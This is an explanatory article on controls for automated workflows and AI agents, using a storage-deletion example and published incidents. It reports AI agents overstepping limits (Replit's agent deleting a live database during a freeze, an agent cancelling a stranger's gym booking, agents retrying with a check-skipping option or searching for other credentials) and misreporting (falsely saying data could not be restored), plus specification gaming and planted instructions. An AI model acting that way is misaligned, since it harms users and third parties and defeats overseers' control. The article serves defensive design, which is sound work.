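# Human review, cautious execution and fail-safe commands in automated operations

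## What an automated workflow does and the four checks on it

An automated workflow is a sequence of commands that software runs with little or no human action between steps. The commands act on live systems, which customers are using at the time. Organisations use these workflows to create user accounts, install new versions of programs, change configurations, move money and delete data they no longer need. The software may be a script, in which an engineer has written out every step in advance, or an AI agent, which uses a language model to work out its own steps towards a goal.

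A Google chapter on the history of the company's automation lists consistency among the main reasons to automate, because nobody performs a procedure the same way hundreds of times, and the variation leads to oversights and bad data. Software also reacts faster than people, and many of Google's services outgrew manual operation long ago. But Google's engineers also describe automation as a force multiplier, and it multiplies mistakes too. An automated loop can keep repeating an error, such as deleting the wrong disk, that a person would make once.

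A specification, human review, cautious execution and a fail-safe final command are four checks that help an automated workflow act as intended or limit the damage when it doesn't. Whether a check can catch an error depends on where in the workflow the error enters.

### The parts of a workflow

A hypothetical company rents out storage and keeps each customer's data on virtual disks called storage volumes. Every night, an AI agent deletes the volumes of customers who have closed their accounts, which are marked by a "closed" flag in the company's records. Tonight's list has 1,200 volumes. Of these, 1,150 belong to closed accounts, but the other 50 belong to current customers whose flags are out of date.

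A trigger is the condition that starts a run. In this workflow it is a set time, and in others it is an alarm. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts work when a service becomes too slow after an update.

The agent then chooses its targets by searching the records for accounts with the flag set and collecting their volumes. The plan is the full set of changes to be made, which tonight is "delete these 1,200 volumes". The commands are the instructions the agent then sends to the storage system, each under a permission that allows it.

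Effects are the changes a workflow makes, which can differ from what its commands specified. Google's engineers give the example of a network failing halfway through the rollout of a new program version to a cluster of machines. The machines may have received the new version but not restarted, or they may have restarted in a state that nobody can verify. The closing step is the last thing the workflow does, which may be only writing a line to a log.

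In the storage example, the workflow chooses the wrong targets, but every later step works. The plan matches the target list, the commands are well formed, and the storage system carries them out. The log shows 1,200 successful deletions, and no error message appears anywhere. Google once wiped a multi-petabyte database cluster in a similar way because its automation treated an unused first disk as proof that a machine held no data. Live copies elsewhere preserved the contents.

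### Scripts and agents

A script repeats its errors exactly. Given tonight's list, it would delete the 50 live volumes along with the rest, and it would make the same mistake on another night with other stale flags. This consistency also lets an engineer who finds the fault reproduce it and fix it everywhere by correcting the code once. Problems tend to arise because the systems around the script change while the code stays the same. Google's engineers found that automation decays quickly unless the team responsible for it is almost obsessive about keeping it current.

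With an agent, the steps themselves are open. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* draws the line at what directs them: predefined code in one kind of system, the model itself in an agent. (Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, keeps the word "workflow" for systems that follow predefined code. The wider sense in use here covers agents too.)

The same instruction can therefore lead to different actions on different nights. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, attributes this to randomness in the model's output, differences in its input text, and changes in the environment. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, add that models often work out a long procedure afresh when they should execute it consistently. They propose packaging procedures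 as reusable instructions, which makes an agent behave somewhat more like a script. Without such measures, an error-free run last night is weaker evidence that tonight's run will succeed for an agent than it is for a script.

An agent may also go beyond its task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the permission system in the company's coding agent, distinguishes several causes. The agent may understand the goal but take a step the user would not have approved, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. It may make an honest mistake about what a command will affect, such as assuming that a shared resource is a test one. Attackers can also plant instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, and a model might pursue a goal of its own.

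Anthropic's examples, adapted from an internal log, involve routine tasks. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user asked to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. In a third case, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. This last case should worry anyone who builds safeguards, because the agent tried to bypass a check that had worked.

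Vague instructions explain some of this, but an agent can also go wrong when its goal is precise. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts. This is usually called specification gaming, which means meeting the goal as written while defeating its purpose.

An agent's freedom can also help. In the storage example, it might notice that a supposedly closed account had a login this morning and leave the volume alone, which a script would do only if somebody had written that test. It might also decide that the backups are clutter and delete those too. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's information technology and media regulator, IMDA, describes most company systems as mixtures of fixed rules and some autonomy, and notes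 that a fixed procedure serves some tasks better than an agent. Nightly deletion by a single rule may well be such a task, though the 50 live volumes would be on the list whether a script or an agent ran it.

### Reversibility and blast radius

An irreversible action is one whose effect nobody can undo at acceptable cost within the time that matters. Suppose the storage company could recover a deleted volume from a backup in three days. The deletion would be reversible for a customer who archives old photographs, but not for a shop that takes its orders from that volume, because the shop can't wait three days. The same command can therefore be reversible for one target and irreversible for another, and its wording doesn't show which.

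IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can move a meeting it booked in error, with one that sends email to outside parties. It also points to actions that create obligations, such as a contract or a sale. The data may be easy to restore after such an action, but erasing the record of a sale, for example, does not cancel the obligation it created.

Blast radius is the most that one command can damage, given its permissions and targets. If the agent deletes volumes one at a time, each command has a blast radius of one volume. If it passes the whole list to the storage system in a single command, the blast radius is 1,200 volumes. If it uses a name pattern instead of a list, with a credential that covers the entire company, the blast radius is every volume the company has. Blast radius doesn't predict the actual harm, which for tonight's list is 50 live volumes however the agent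 sends it.

Permissions largely set that ceiling. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an organisation gives an agent write access across the file system so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. It could not have cleaned up the logs if the organisation had restricted its write access to the files that patches change.

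The plainest restriction is to let a tool read and not write. A read-only tool cannot delete a volume, though it can still leak what is on it. Bilal and colleagues build this distinction into a formal ladder of autonomy, in which each rung *k* is a set of three things:

*A*ₖ = (read-only tools, write-capable tools, gates)

A gate is a control that the agent cannot bypass, such as a policy check or a person's approval. Two agents with the same model and goal can thus stand on different rungs. When a service slows down after an update, the agent in the paper's example mostly reads. It looks up recent changes, runs a few queries on logs and measurements, and proposes a remedy such as switching the new feature off. Only the remedy changes anything and has to pass the gates. The paper also separates permission to draft a change from permission to apply it, so a person can review the draft before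 it is applied.

### The four checks

*Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) gives a practical reason for building checks around automation. Perot and Schulman, both engineers at Google, found it easier to safeguard the automation there than to fix everything that used it. The four checks safeguard automation at different moments and serve different purposes.

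A specification, written before the run, states what a workflow is to achieve, on which targets, under which conditions, and what it must never do. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends clear, constrained objectives together with explicit "do-not-do" rules. The specification also determines what counts as an error. For example, "delete every volume whose account carries the closed flag" and "delete the volumes of customers who have left" usually produce the same list. But if 50 of the flagged volumes belong to customers who have not left, deleting them is an error only under the second instruction.

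Human review happens at decision points, where a person judges a proposed, running or finished action and can stop or reverse it. The person may approve the whole set of intended changes before the agent makes any of them (plan review), or approve each command just before it runs (per-action approval). The Australian Signals Directorate wants the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

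Approving differs from monitoring, in which a person watches the run and can interrupt it. If the person is away, a command that needs approval waits, while a command that is only monitored runs. Monitoring also requires time to react, and IMDA notes that agents act so fast that oversight may not detect an unauthorised action before it does harm. If a deletion completes at once, a monitor can at best save the volumes still on the list.

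Requiring approval stops work until someone answers. Google's engineers see no sense in having a person press a button marked "Allow system to continue to run" during a well-defined routine such as moving traffic off a failed machine. Reviewers also become less attentive as requests accumulate, which is known as approval fatigue.

IMDA sets out four levels of human involvement, from closest to loosest. At the first, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the person can take over or pause it at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures. At the fourth, it needs no approval. IMDA says the human "observes" at this level, but it describes a possible audit after the fact, so an auditor could find the 50 deletions in the morning and perhaps repair them,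 but could not interrupt them.

Cautious execution applies during the run. It means carrying out a workflow so that errors show early and do little harm, through rehearsal, small batches, limits and repeated checks. Anthropic mentions one of the simplest limits, a maximum number of rounds after which an agent has to stop. These measures can limit harm even if nobody foresaw the particular error. A cap on deletions per hour works the same way whether the fault is a stale flag, a badly written query or an agent that has misread its instructions.

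The last check is a fail-safe final command, given at the end of a run or when an operator has only one command left. It is designed to leave the system in a safe state even if everything before it went wrong and no one yet understands the fault. A safe state is a condition, known in advance, in which waiting does no serious harm.

"Fail-safe final command" is a convenient label, not a standard term, for several established devices that engineers know by separate names. The Australian Signals Directorate, which doesn't formally define "fail-safe", recommends defaults that make an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. It lists rollback, which means returning to an earlier version known to work, as a separate measure. A system can have either one without the other. For example, an agent that stops halfway through tonight's list leaves the remaining volumes intact but doesn't restore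 the ones it already deleted.

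## Specification: stating what the workflow may and may not do

The storage company could start its nightly deletion with the instruction "remove old volumes". An experienced engineer there would probably guess what it means, but an agent has to interpret it alone. "Old" could refer to the day a customer created the volume, the last time anyone used it or the day the account closed. An agent that went by creation date would start with the volumes of the company's longest-standing customers. "Remove" could mean detaching a volume from a machine, moving it to cheaper storage or destroying it. If the company also keeps its backups on volumes, the instruction covers those too.

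### The parts of a usable specification

A usable specification states in writing, before the run, what the workflow may and may not do. It starts with the goal, which is the outcome the company wants, and the exact targets, which are the particular objects the workflow may change. It also lists preconditions, which are facts the workflow must confirm before it acts on a target, and invariants, which are conditions that must hold throughout the run. If an invariant stops being true, the workflow halts. Forbidden actions stay forbidden even when they would serve the goal. The specification also states who may order the run, with which credentials, and who may grant an exception. Finally, it lists the circumstances in which the workflow must stop and ask a person.

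For the nightly deletion, the company might write:

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Goal | Free the space held by customers who have left, without interrupting service to anyone else |
| Exact targets | The volume identifiers on tonight's list, each with its account number; no name patterns |
| Preconditions, tested just before each deletion | The billing system shows that the customer's paid period ended at least 30 days ago; the customer's closure request is on file; no machine is using the volume |
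| Conditions throughout | The billing system is answering queries; the company can still restore every volume the run has deleted; no change freeze is in force |
| Forbidden actions | Deleting backups; editing account records; retrying with an option that skips a check |
| Authority | The head of storage operations orders the run and alone grants exceptions; the agent uses only the credential issued for this task |
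| Stop and ask the on-call engineer | A record is missing; two records disagree about who owns a volume; ten volumes have failed a precondition |

None of the preconditions uses the "closed" flag. The 50 live volumes are on the list because that flag was wrong, so checking it again would not catch them. The billing system keeps a separate record of what each customer has paid for. A current customer's volume fails the billing test because the paid period is still running, and after the tenth failure the run stops and somebody looks into the flag. The closure request would not be enough alone, because some of the 50 customers may have closed their accounts and later come back. A test for recent use would not be enough either, because a customer who archives old photographs might not open the volume for a year. The billing test adds nothing if the billing system copies its data from the same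 stale records, so someone has to find out where each record comes from.

The workflow tests each volume just before deleting it, because a customer can reopen an account after the agent has drawn up the list. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the same problem with permissions. If a system checks them only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision.

It is easy to leave out who has authority to give orders, because everyone in the office already knows, but an agent may not have that information. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can make the agent change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took the actions. Security engineers call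 this a confused deputy problem.

A workflow's authority also covers which credentials it may use. Anthropic records a case in which an agent's login failed partway through a task and the agent began searching configuration files for other access tokens. A specification that names one credential makes this search clearly a violation, where it might otherwise have passed for a resourceful fix.

### Instructions and enforced limits

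An instruction is text that an agent reads and ought to follow, such as "Do not delete backups". An enforced limit makes the action fail whatever the agent attempts, for example because the backup store rejects the agent's credential. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may bypass even system-level instructions to achieve their objectives, and recommends constraints that agents cannot override. It also wants organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, since an agent that can do so can remove the limit.

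In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a software business community, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform where users build apps by describing them in ordinary language. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing. By SaaStr's account, his instructions included eleven separate warnings in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it himself.

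Several accounts repeat the agent's explanation that it panicked when it saw empty query results. But a language model's description of its own conduct is weak evidence of the cause, and this agent had just given a false description of the backups.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent, while working in development, had deleted data from the production (live) database, and wrote that this "should never be possible". NDTV quotes his promise of a refund and a post-mortem. SaaStr had not realised that its app used a single database for development and live data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production at the time. SaaStr also says that Replit's architecture made it impossible to enforce a code freeze. The freeze was therefore only an instruction, and the agent could reach the live data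 throughout.

Replit responded by separating the development and production databases. Its current documentation says that the agent has enforced read-only access to a copy of the production database and cannot modify the original. However, if the agent removes a column from the development database, publishing the app removes it from the production database too. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the protection here depends on a person reading the notice. Renaming a column also deletes its live data unless the user confirms that the change is a rename. An app's owner can also connect it to an outside database, which needs its own limit.

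Some rules are hard to turn into enforced limits, because the system needs a fact it can test, such as the end date of a paid period. A storage system can refuse every deletion in the backup store because it can check whether the data is stored there. To protect current customers' volumes, it must be able to identify current customers, and the company's flag for this is wrong in 50 cases tonight. Rules that lack a testable fact remain instructions, and the company has to assume that an agent will sometimes break them.

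### From a vague request to a destructive command

Two requests in Anthropic's incident log, "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job", gave the agent a goal but not the rest of a specification. The first didn't specify where the branches were or what counted as old, and the second included no job identifier. The agent guessed the missing details, and the job it picked could have belonged to someone else.

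The resulting commands were specific. A colleague who read only the command to delete a job would have seen an exact target, with no sign that the agent had guessed it. Vagueness is easy to spot in a request, but once the agent has filled the gaps with guesses, a reader can't tell from the command which details were guessed and which were ordered.

Anthropic has tried to address this in its classifier, a second model that checks the agent's commands in place of a person. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. Under this rule, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an order. The classifier still lets some dangerous commands through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but accepted consent that did not cover the command. For example, one user had asked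 the agent to clean up a pull request, which is a proposed change to a code project, and the classifier wrongly took this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the project's history on the server.

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a note on a case in which the damage fell on a stranger. ABC News had reported it the day before, and the other published accounts rely on that report. An Australian man was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks, to book gym classes. He was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether there was a way to move up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling whose reservation. It tested this on the person in first place, and the cancellation went through. When the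 man asked it to put the person back, it had no way to do so. (IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System* has him taking first place. The agent's own message puts him third, which is where one cancellation above him would leave him.)

The Australian Signals Directorate treats the case as specification gaming, and it lists ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the factors that raise the risk. Both were present here. The man asked a question, and the agent treated it as an order. The same agent had already booked him into classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. According to IBTimes UK, the gym's website displayed the booking limits, but the underlying system did not enforce them. Lemkin's freeze also existed only as text.

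The request also lacked a rule against touching other people's bookings. Hardly anyone would think to give a human assistant that rule. A specification for an agent has to include some rules that people take for granted, and those are the hardest to remember.

### Two wrong specifications without AI

Conventional software can do as much damage when its specification is wrong. Google Cloud and the software company Atlassian have each published an account of such a case. Both companies had an interest in how the incidents were portrayed, but their accounts admit errors that outsiders could hardly have discovered.

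UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, ran some of its systems in a private cloud, a set of machines that Google Cloud reserves for one customer. In May 2024, Google's systems deleted this private cloud. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to early 2023, when Google's operators set up the private cloud with an internal tool and left one parameter blank. The tool applied a default term of one year, and Google's systems automatically deleted the private cloud when the term ended. Google did not know about this default at the time of the set-up. An earlier joint statement on UniSuper's website (2024) mentioned only a misconfiguration during the set-up. UniSuper's online services were down for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*.

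Google Cloud says its operators followed internal control protocols, so the protocols must have allowed the value to be left blank. A better tool would have refused to continue, because a missing value doesn't indicate what the customer wants. UniSuper received no warning because Google's notification rule covered deletions requested by the customer, and nobody had requested this one. The rule should have required notice before any deletion, whatever the reason. Backups in another Google service survived and helped with the recovery. Google has since retired the tool and checked its other private clouds for the same fault.

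In April 2022, Atlassian, which makes project management software, specified the wrong targets for a deletion. It wanted to delete an outdated app from the sites of customers who had installed it. A site holds all of a customer's Atlassian products. The team requesting the deletion supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of the identifiers of the app (Atlassian, 2022). The deletion interface accepted both kinds of identifier and did not warn whether it was about to delete an app or a whole site.

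Other engineers reviewed which interface the script called and how, but did not check the identifiers. A test in a separate environment could not have exposed the mistake, because the identifiers did not exist there. The first live run, on 30 sites, went well because the identifiers for those sites dated from before the misunderstanding and were correct. The next run used the wrong list and deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm, because the deletions went through a standard procedure, and the company learned of the problem from a customer's support request. Some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back. If a specification is wrong, every later check can miss the error, since reviewers and tests may only confirm that the script does what somebody asked for.

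Atlassian had earlier described a different second error. The script could either mark sites for deletion, which leaves them recoverable, or delete them permanently, and the engineers ran it in the permanent mode, according to iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*. The full review instead gives the missing warning as the second problem. In either case, if a specification had named the app, the site and the kind of deletion, the script could have looked up each identifier, compared it with the specification and stopped at the first one that did not belong to the app.

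Atlassian responded partly with enforced limits. It immediately blocked bulk site deletions and adopted a policy of "soft deletes", which keep data recoverable for a set period before the system permanently removes it. That November, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced the number of services that could carry out deletions and that it planned to delay site deletions. Its other measures concerned restoring many sites at once, managing large incidents and communicating with customers.

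### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Every component in the Atlassian case worked as its designers intended. The script used the identifiers it received, and the interface deleted what the script specified. The Australian Signals Directorate argues that the security risks of agent systems also often come from interactions between components, and that checking each component separately is not enough. It recommends system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

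In STPA, an analyst takes each command that a person or program can issue and looks for circumstances in which it would lead to harm. Leveson calls a command in such circumstances an unsafe control action, and she distinguishes four kinds:

- The controller fails to issue a command that safety requires.
- The controller issues a command that causes harm.
- The controller issues a command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
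- The controller stops a command too soon or keeps it going too long.

The analyst then turns each finding into a rule that prevents it. In the storage example, the agent might delete a volume while the customer is still paying for it, so the rule is that the paid period must have ended before deletion. The agent might also delete a volume before the backup has finished, so it must confirm the backup first. Failing to issue a command can also do harm. If a former customer has a legal right to have personal data erased, leaving the volume in place is an error, so the specification needs a deadline for deleting it.

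Leveson's last kind of unsafe control action, a command stopped too soon or applied too long, applies only to commands that have a duration, such as a change freeze, and not to nearly instantaneous ones, such as deleting one volume. If the freeze ends while engineers are still repairing the account records, the agent will work from a half-corrected list. The specification should therefore name the person who may lift the freeze.

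The method is valuable largely because the analyst doesn't have to foresee the cause. An analyst can write "the agent deletes a volume that a customer is using" without knowing how a flag goes stale, and the same sentence covers a misread instruction, a faulty query and a malicious request. The analyst must still list the right commands and imagine the right circumstances. An analyst who did not know that Atlassian's interface could delete whole sites would have studied the command "delete app" and missed the deletion of sites.

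### Can a specification be complete?

A sceptic could say that specification is hopeless because nobody can write down every rule. The cases above lend some support to this view. Google's operators could not have written a rule about a default they didn't know existed, and the gym-goer would have had to imagine an agent that experiments on strangers. When a user switches on auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code drops standing permissions known to let an agent run arbitrary code, but the company concedes that any list of such permissions will "inevitably be incomplete".

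A specification can be useful without being complete. It has to limit the harm and define when the workflow must stop, and neither requires a list of everything that could go wrong. The company can list what the workflow may do and forbid the rest. If the nightly deletion may only delete listed volumes, the company doesn't need a separate rule against editing firewall logs. The specification can also handle cases that the company overlooked. Suppose that a few customers have a free plan and so have no paid period. The preconditions in the table don't mention them, but the run stops because their billing records are missing. If the company can also restore any deleted volume for 30 days, it can recover a customer's data after an error that passes every rule, as long as someone notices in time.

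A limit on one kind of harm can leave another kind unlimited. Atlassian had a limit of one hour on how much recent data a customer could lose, and it kept to that limit. But it missed its target for how fast it would restore service, because it could restore a single site but had never prepared to restore hundreds at once. A company that depends on its software every day may care more about two weeks without it than about an hour of lost data.

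The rule "ask if you are unsure" works only if the agent notices that a case is uncertain, and it may not. The Australian Signals Directorate observes that developers typically train language models to produce answers that people rate highly, rather than to recognise questions beyond their knowledge. The agent that was told to cancel a job had only a near match for the name, but it went ahead. A rule such as "ask if the billing record is missing" doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, because ordinary code can check for the record and halt the run even if the agent would have continued.

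Stopping also has a downside. The storage company loses only some disk space if it leaves 1,200 volumes alone until morning. But if a workflow is restoring a hospital's failed booking system, every hour of waiting does harm, so the workflow's specification must also name a safe action to take while a person decides.

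## Cautious execution: testing, small steps and limits

Cautious execution deals with errors that are still in the plan when the run begins. Suppose the storage company adopts the billing test, but nobody notices that the billing system copies its data from the same stale records as the "closed" flag. All 1,200 volumes, including the 50 that belong to current customers, pass every precondition. The company can still rehearse the deletion, restrict what the agent can reach, start with a few volumes and stop if something goes wrong.

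### Before the first deletion

A dry run reports what a command would change without changing it. The agent searches the live records and lists volumes as usual, but the storage system deletes nothing. This catches errors of scope. If a badly written name pattern matched 40,000 volumes instead of 1,200, the total alone would reveal the mistake. Tonight's list looks normal, though, because the dry run reads the same wrong records as the real run.

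A dry run's report can also become outdated before the company acts on it. If the company does the dry run at 6 p.m. and starts deleting at 2 a.m., a customer may reopen an account at 9 p.m., and the report will no longer be accurate. The problem gets worse if the agent repeats its search at 2 a.m., because it may find volumes that were not in the report. The company can prevent this by saving the identifiers from the dry run and deleting only those volumes, but the facts about them can still change before deletion.

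A person's approval goes out of date in the same way when it is based on a dry run. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a partial remedy for AI agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. The reviewer sees the exact command and a dry-run comparison of the system before and after it. The approval covers only that command, and it expires. The same command can have a different effect an hour later, so the approval has to expire quickly if the system changes quickly.

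Next, the company issues the agent's credential. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. Tonight's credential could allow only the deletion of the listed volumes, and only until 4 a.m. It would block deletion of the backups and stop a forgotten process from resuming next week with an old list. It would not protect the 50 live volumes, because they are on the list.

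Saved permissions can also become outdated. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker exploits a customer support agent's saved permissions and then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

The specification's tests just before each deletion detect that the customer came back at 9 p.m., and permissions should be checked then too. If the agent checks a volume and then sends a separate command to delete it, the volume could still change in between. The storage system can avoid acting on an outdated check by combining the two steps. For example, each volume's record could have a version number that rises with every change, and the agent's delete command could include the last number it read. The storage system would reject the command if the numbers no longer matched. These checks don't protect the 50 live volumes, because their records are wrong each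 time the agent reads them.

### A small first batch

The agent now deletes a few volumes and waits. This is the first step that can reveal the 50 live volumes, because it doesn't depend on the company's records. A customer whose volume was deleted will get errors regardless of how the volume was flagged.

The first batch has to contain at least one live volume to reveal anything. If a list has *N* volumes, *K* of them live, and the agent picks *n* at random, the chance that it picks no live ones is

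P(no live volume) = C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a batch of 20 this works out as 1150/1200 × 1149/1199 × … × 1131/1181, which is about 0.42. The table compares it with two larger batches.

| Size of first batch | Live volumes in it, on average | Chance that it contains none |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 0.07 |
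| 100 | 4.2 | 0.01 |

A larger batch is more likely to expose the fault, but it also destroys more live volumes in doing so.

The formula works only if the test items are chosen at random. Atlassian's successful first run gave no information about the later sites, because only the first 30 had correct identifiers. The storage company would make a similar mistake if it started with its oldest accounts and the stale flags were all on recent ones.

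The company can treat these figures as the chance of missing the fault only if it also assumes a perfect alarm, one that always sounds during the waiting period if the batch contains even one live volume. If each deleted live volume has only an even chance of setting off the alarm, the chance that a batch of 60 passes without an alarm rises from 0.07 to more than 0.25, and if the alarm is broken, every batch passes.

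### Waiting and growing

Before the run, the company should choose the alarm signal, the level that counts as trouble, and how long to wait after each batch. "Watch for problems" is too vague, because an engineer at 2 a.m. can explain away almost any number. A better rule would be to wait an hour after each batch and stop if any program tries to read a deleted volume. To test the alarm, the company can create a volume, have a test program read it every minute, and include it in the first batch. If deleting that volume doesn't set off the alarm, the run stops.

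Waiting an hour reveals only harm that someone notices in that time. A shop that uses its volume to take orders will notice almost at once, but a customer who archives old photographs may not look at them for months.

If the first batch passes, the next can be larger. Suppose the batches are 20, 60, 180 and then the remaining 940. The first batch misses the fault 42% of the time, but the chance that the first two both miss it is only about 3%. With a perfect alarm, this schedule loses about two live volumes on average. Starting with 60 and going on to 180 would lose about three, and deleting everything at once would lose all 50. The small first batch is worthwhile because it often finds the fault with the fewest live volumes lost.

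### Caps and automatic halts

A cap can limit how many volumes a run may delete in total. It catches an oversized target list even when every command is well formed. If the company rarely deletes more than 1,500 volumes in a night, a cap of 1,500 would stop the list of 40,000 but allow tonight's.

A rate cap limits how many volumes the agent may delete in an hour, which gives people time to notice a fault. Atlassian's script deleted about 38 sites a minute. At that pace, the agent would delete every volume on the storage company's list in about half an hour. With a cap of 60 an hour, it would take 20 hours, and if people took two hours to notice a fault, the agent would delete about five live volumes on average in that time. The cap has to apply to the whole job, because with a separate cap for each session, an agent that opens ten sessions can delete ten times as many volumes.

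An automatic halt stops the run when the alarm signal crosses its threshold, without waiting for a person. Engineers often call this a circuit breaker, after the switch that cuts the current in an overloaded electrical circuit. It catches growing harm that software can measure. The halt has to be outside the agent's control, since an agent may treat it as an obstacle, like the agent that repeated a deployment with an option to skip the failed check. Stopping doesn't repair anything, and whether to roll back, stay in the current state or shut down is a separate decision.

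### What operators changed after outages

On 28 February 2017, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) engineer was investigating a slow billing system for S3, the company's storage service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2017) reports that the engineer ran a command meant to remove a small number of servers, but one input was wrong and the command removed more than intended. The removed servers supported two other parts of S3, including the index that records where every stored object is. Both parts needed a full restart, and S3 in that region did not work normally again for more than four hours.

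The engineer was authorized to run the command and was following an established playbook. The tool did not block the command, and AWS concluded that it had allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly. AWS changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a part of the system below its minimum capacity. This minimum is a particularly good limit because enforcing it doesn't require knowing how many servers the engineer meant to remove.

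The repair took longer than expected, partly because AWS had not fully restarted the index in its larger regions for many years. AWS also could not update its public status page for two hours because the page's administration tool relied on S3. An alarm can fail in the same way if it depends on the system the workflow is changing.

In July 2024, a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, by Microsoft's estimate. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, the file called for 21 inputs, but the program that read it supplied only 20. The tool that checks such files before release also had an error and passed the file. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers could not restart properly to receive the correction, and people had to repair them by hand. The company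 had been releasing new versions of its program in stages, but it sent this type of file to everyone at once. It has since introduced staged releases for these files too, added a check on the number of inputs, and given customers more control over when they receive the files.

Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, had a similar gap. Its software uses a file of traits to judge whether a request comes from a person or a bot, and a database query rebuilds the file every five minutes. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions made the query return duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the duplicates took it over the software's limit of 200, and the new file went out to the whole network.

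The limit was meant to control memory use, but the software had no safe way to handle a file that exceeded it. In the newer version, the program that handles web traffic crashed. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots could have turned away real visitors. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours later, after engineers stopped the automatic updates and restored an earlier file. A limit on a file's size is much more useful if the software rejects an oversized file and keeps using the last good one.

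### Cloudflare's "fail small" programme

On 5 December 2025, a second configuration change caused failures for 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2026) traces both outages to configuration changes that reached its data centres in hundreds of cities within seconds, whereas the company released new software in monitored stages. It started a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small" to release configuration changes in the same way.

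Under this method, each team decides in advance which measurements indicate success or failure, how the release will proceed and what to do if it fails. A new version goes first to Cloudflare's employees, then to growing shares of its customers, starting with those on the free plan. If a step fails, the system automatically reverts the release. Teams can choose longer waits, or stricter error thresholds that sometimes stop a harmless release. Releasing to free customers first limits the damage but makes the sample less representative, since a fault in a feature that only paying customers use won't appear among them.

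While the programme was under way, Cloudflare had an outage that closely resembles the storage example. It affected customers who bring their own blocks of internet addresses, which Cloudflare announces to other networks so that traffic can reach them. Tuber and Trumic (2026) report in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that engineers had written a cleanup task to remove blocks that customers no longer wanted. The task was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left the filter's value empty. As in the UniSuper case, software supplied a meaning for the blank value. The server returned every block, and the task began deleting them all.

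The task started at 17:56, and an engineer stopped it at 18:46. By then Cloudflare had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks, and the customers' services on those addresses had become unreachable. Three quarters of the blocks were still in place because the task worked gradually, removing about 22 a minute on average. At that rate, a cap of 100 deletions would have stopped it in about five minutes.

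Earlier tests had missed the error. Tuber and Trumic report that the mock data was inadequate and that engineers had tested the steps a customer would take, but not a task that makes changes by itself. The task was part of the "fail small" programme, which aimed to replace risky manual work with safer automation. Cloudflare introduced it before finishing the staged release system for this data. The company then planned a circuit breaker that would stop changes when deletions happened too fast or too widely.

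In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had completed the programme. Most internal configuration changes now go out gradually, with health monitoring and automatic reversal. The company says if the November change happened again, the system would detect it before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic. The claim is plausible, but it is Cloudflare's own and concerns a fault its engineers had already studied in detail.

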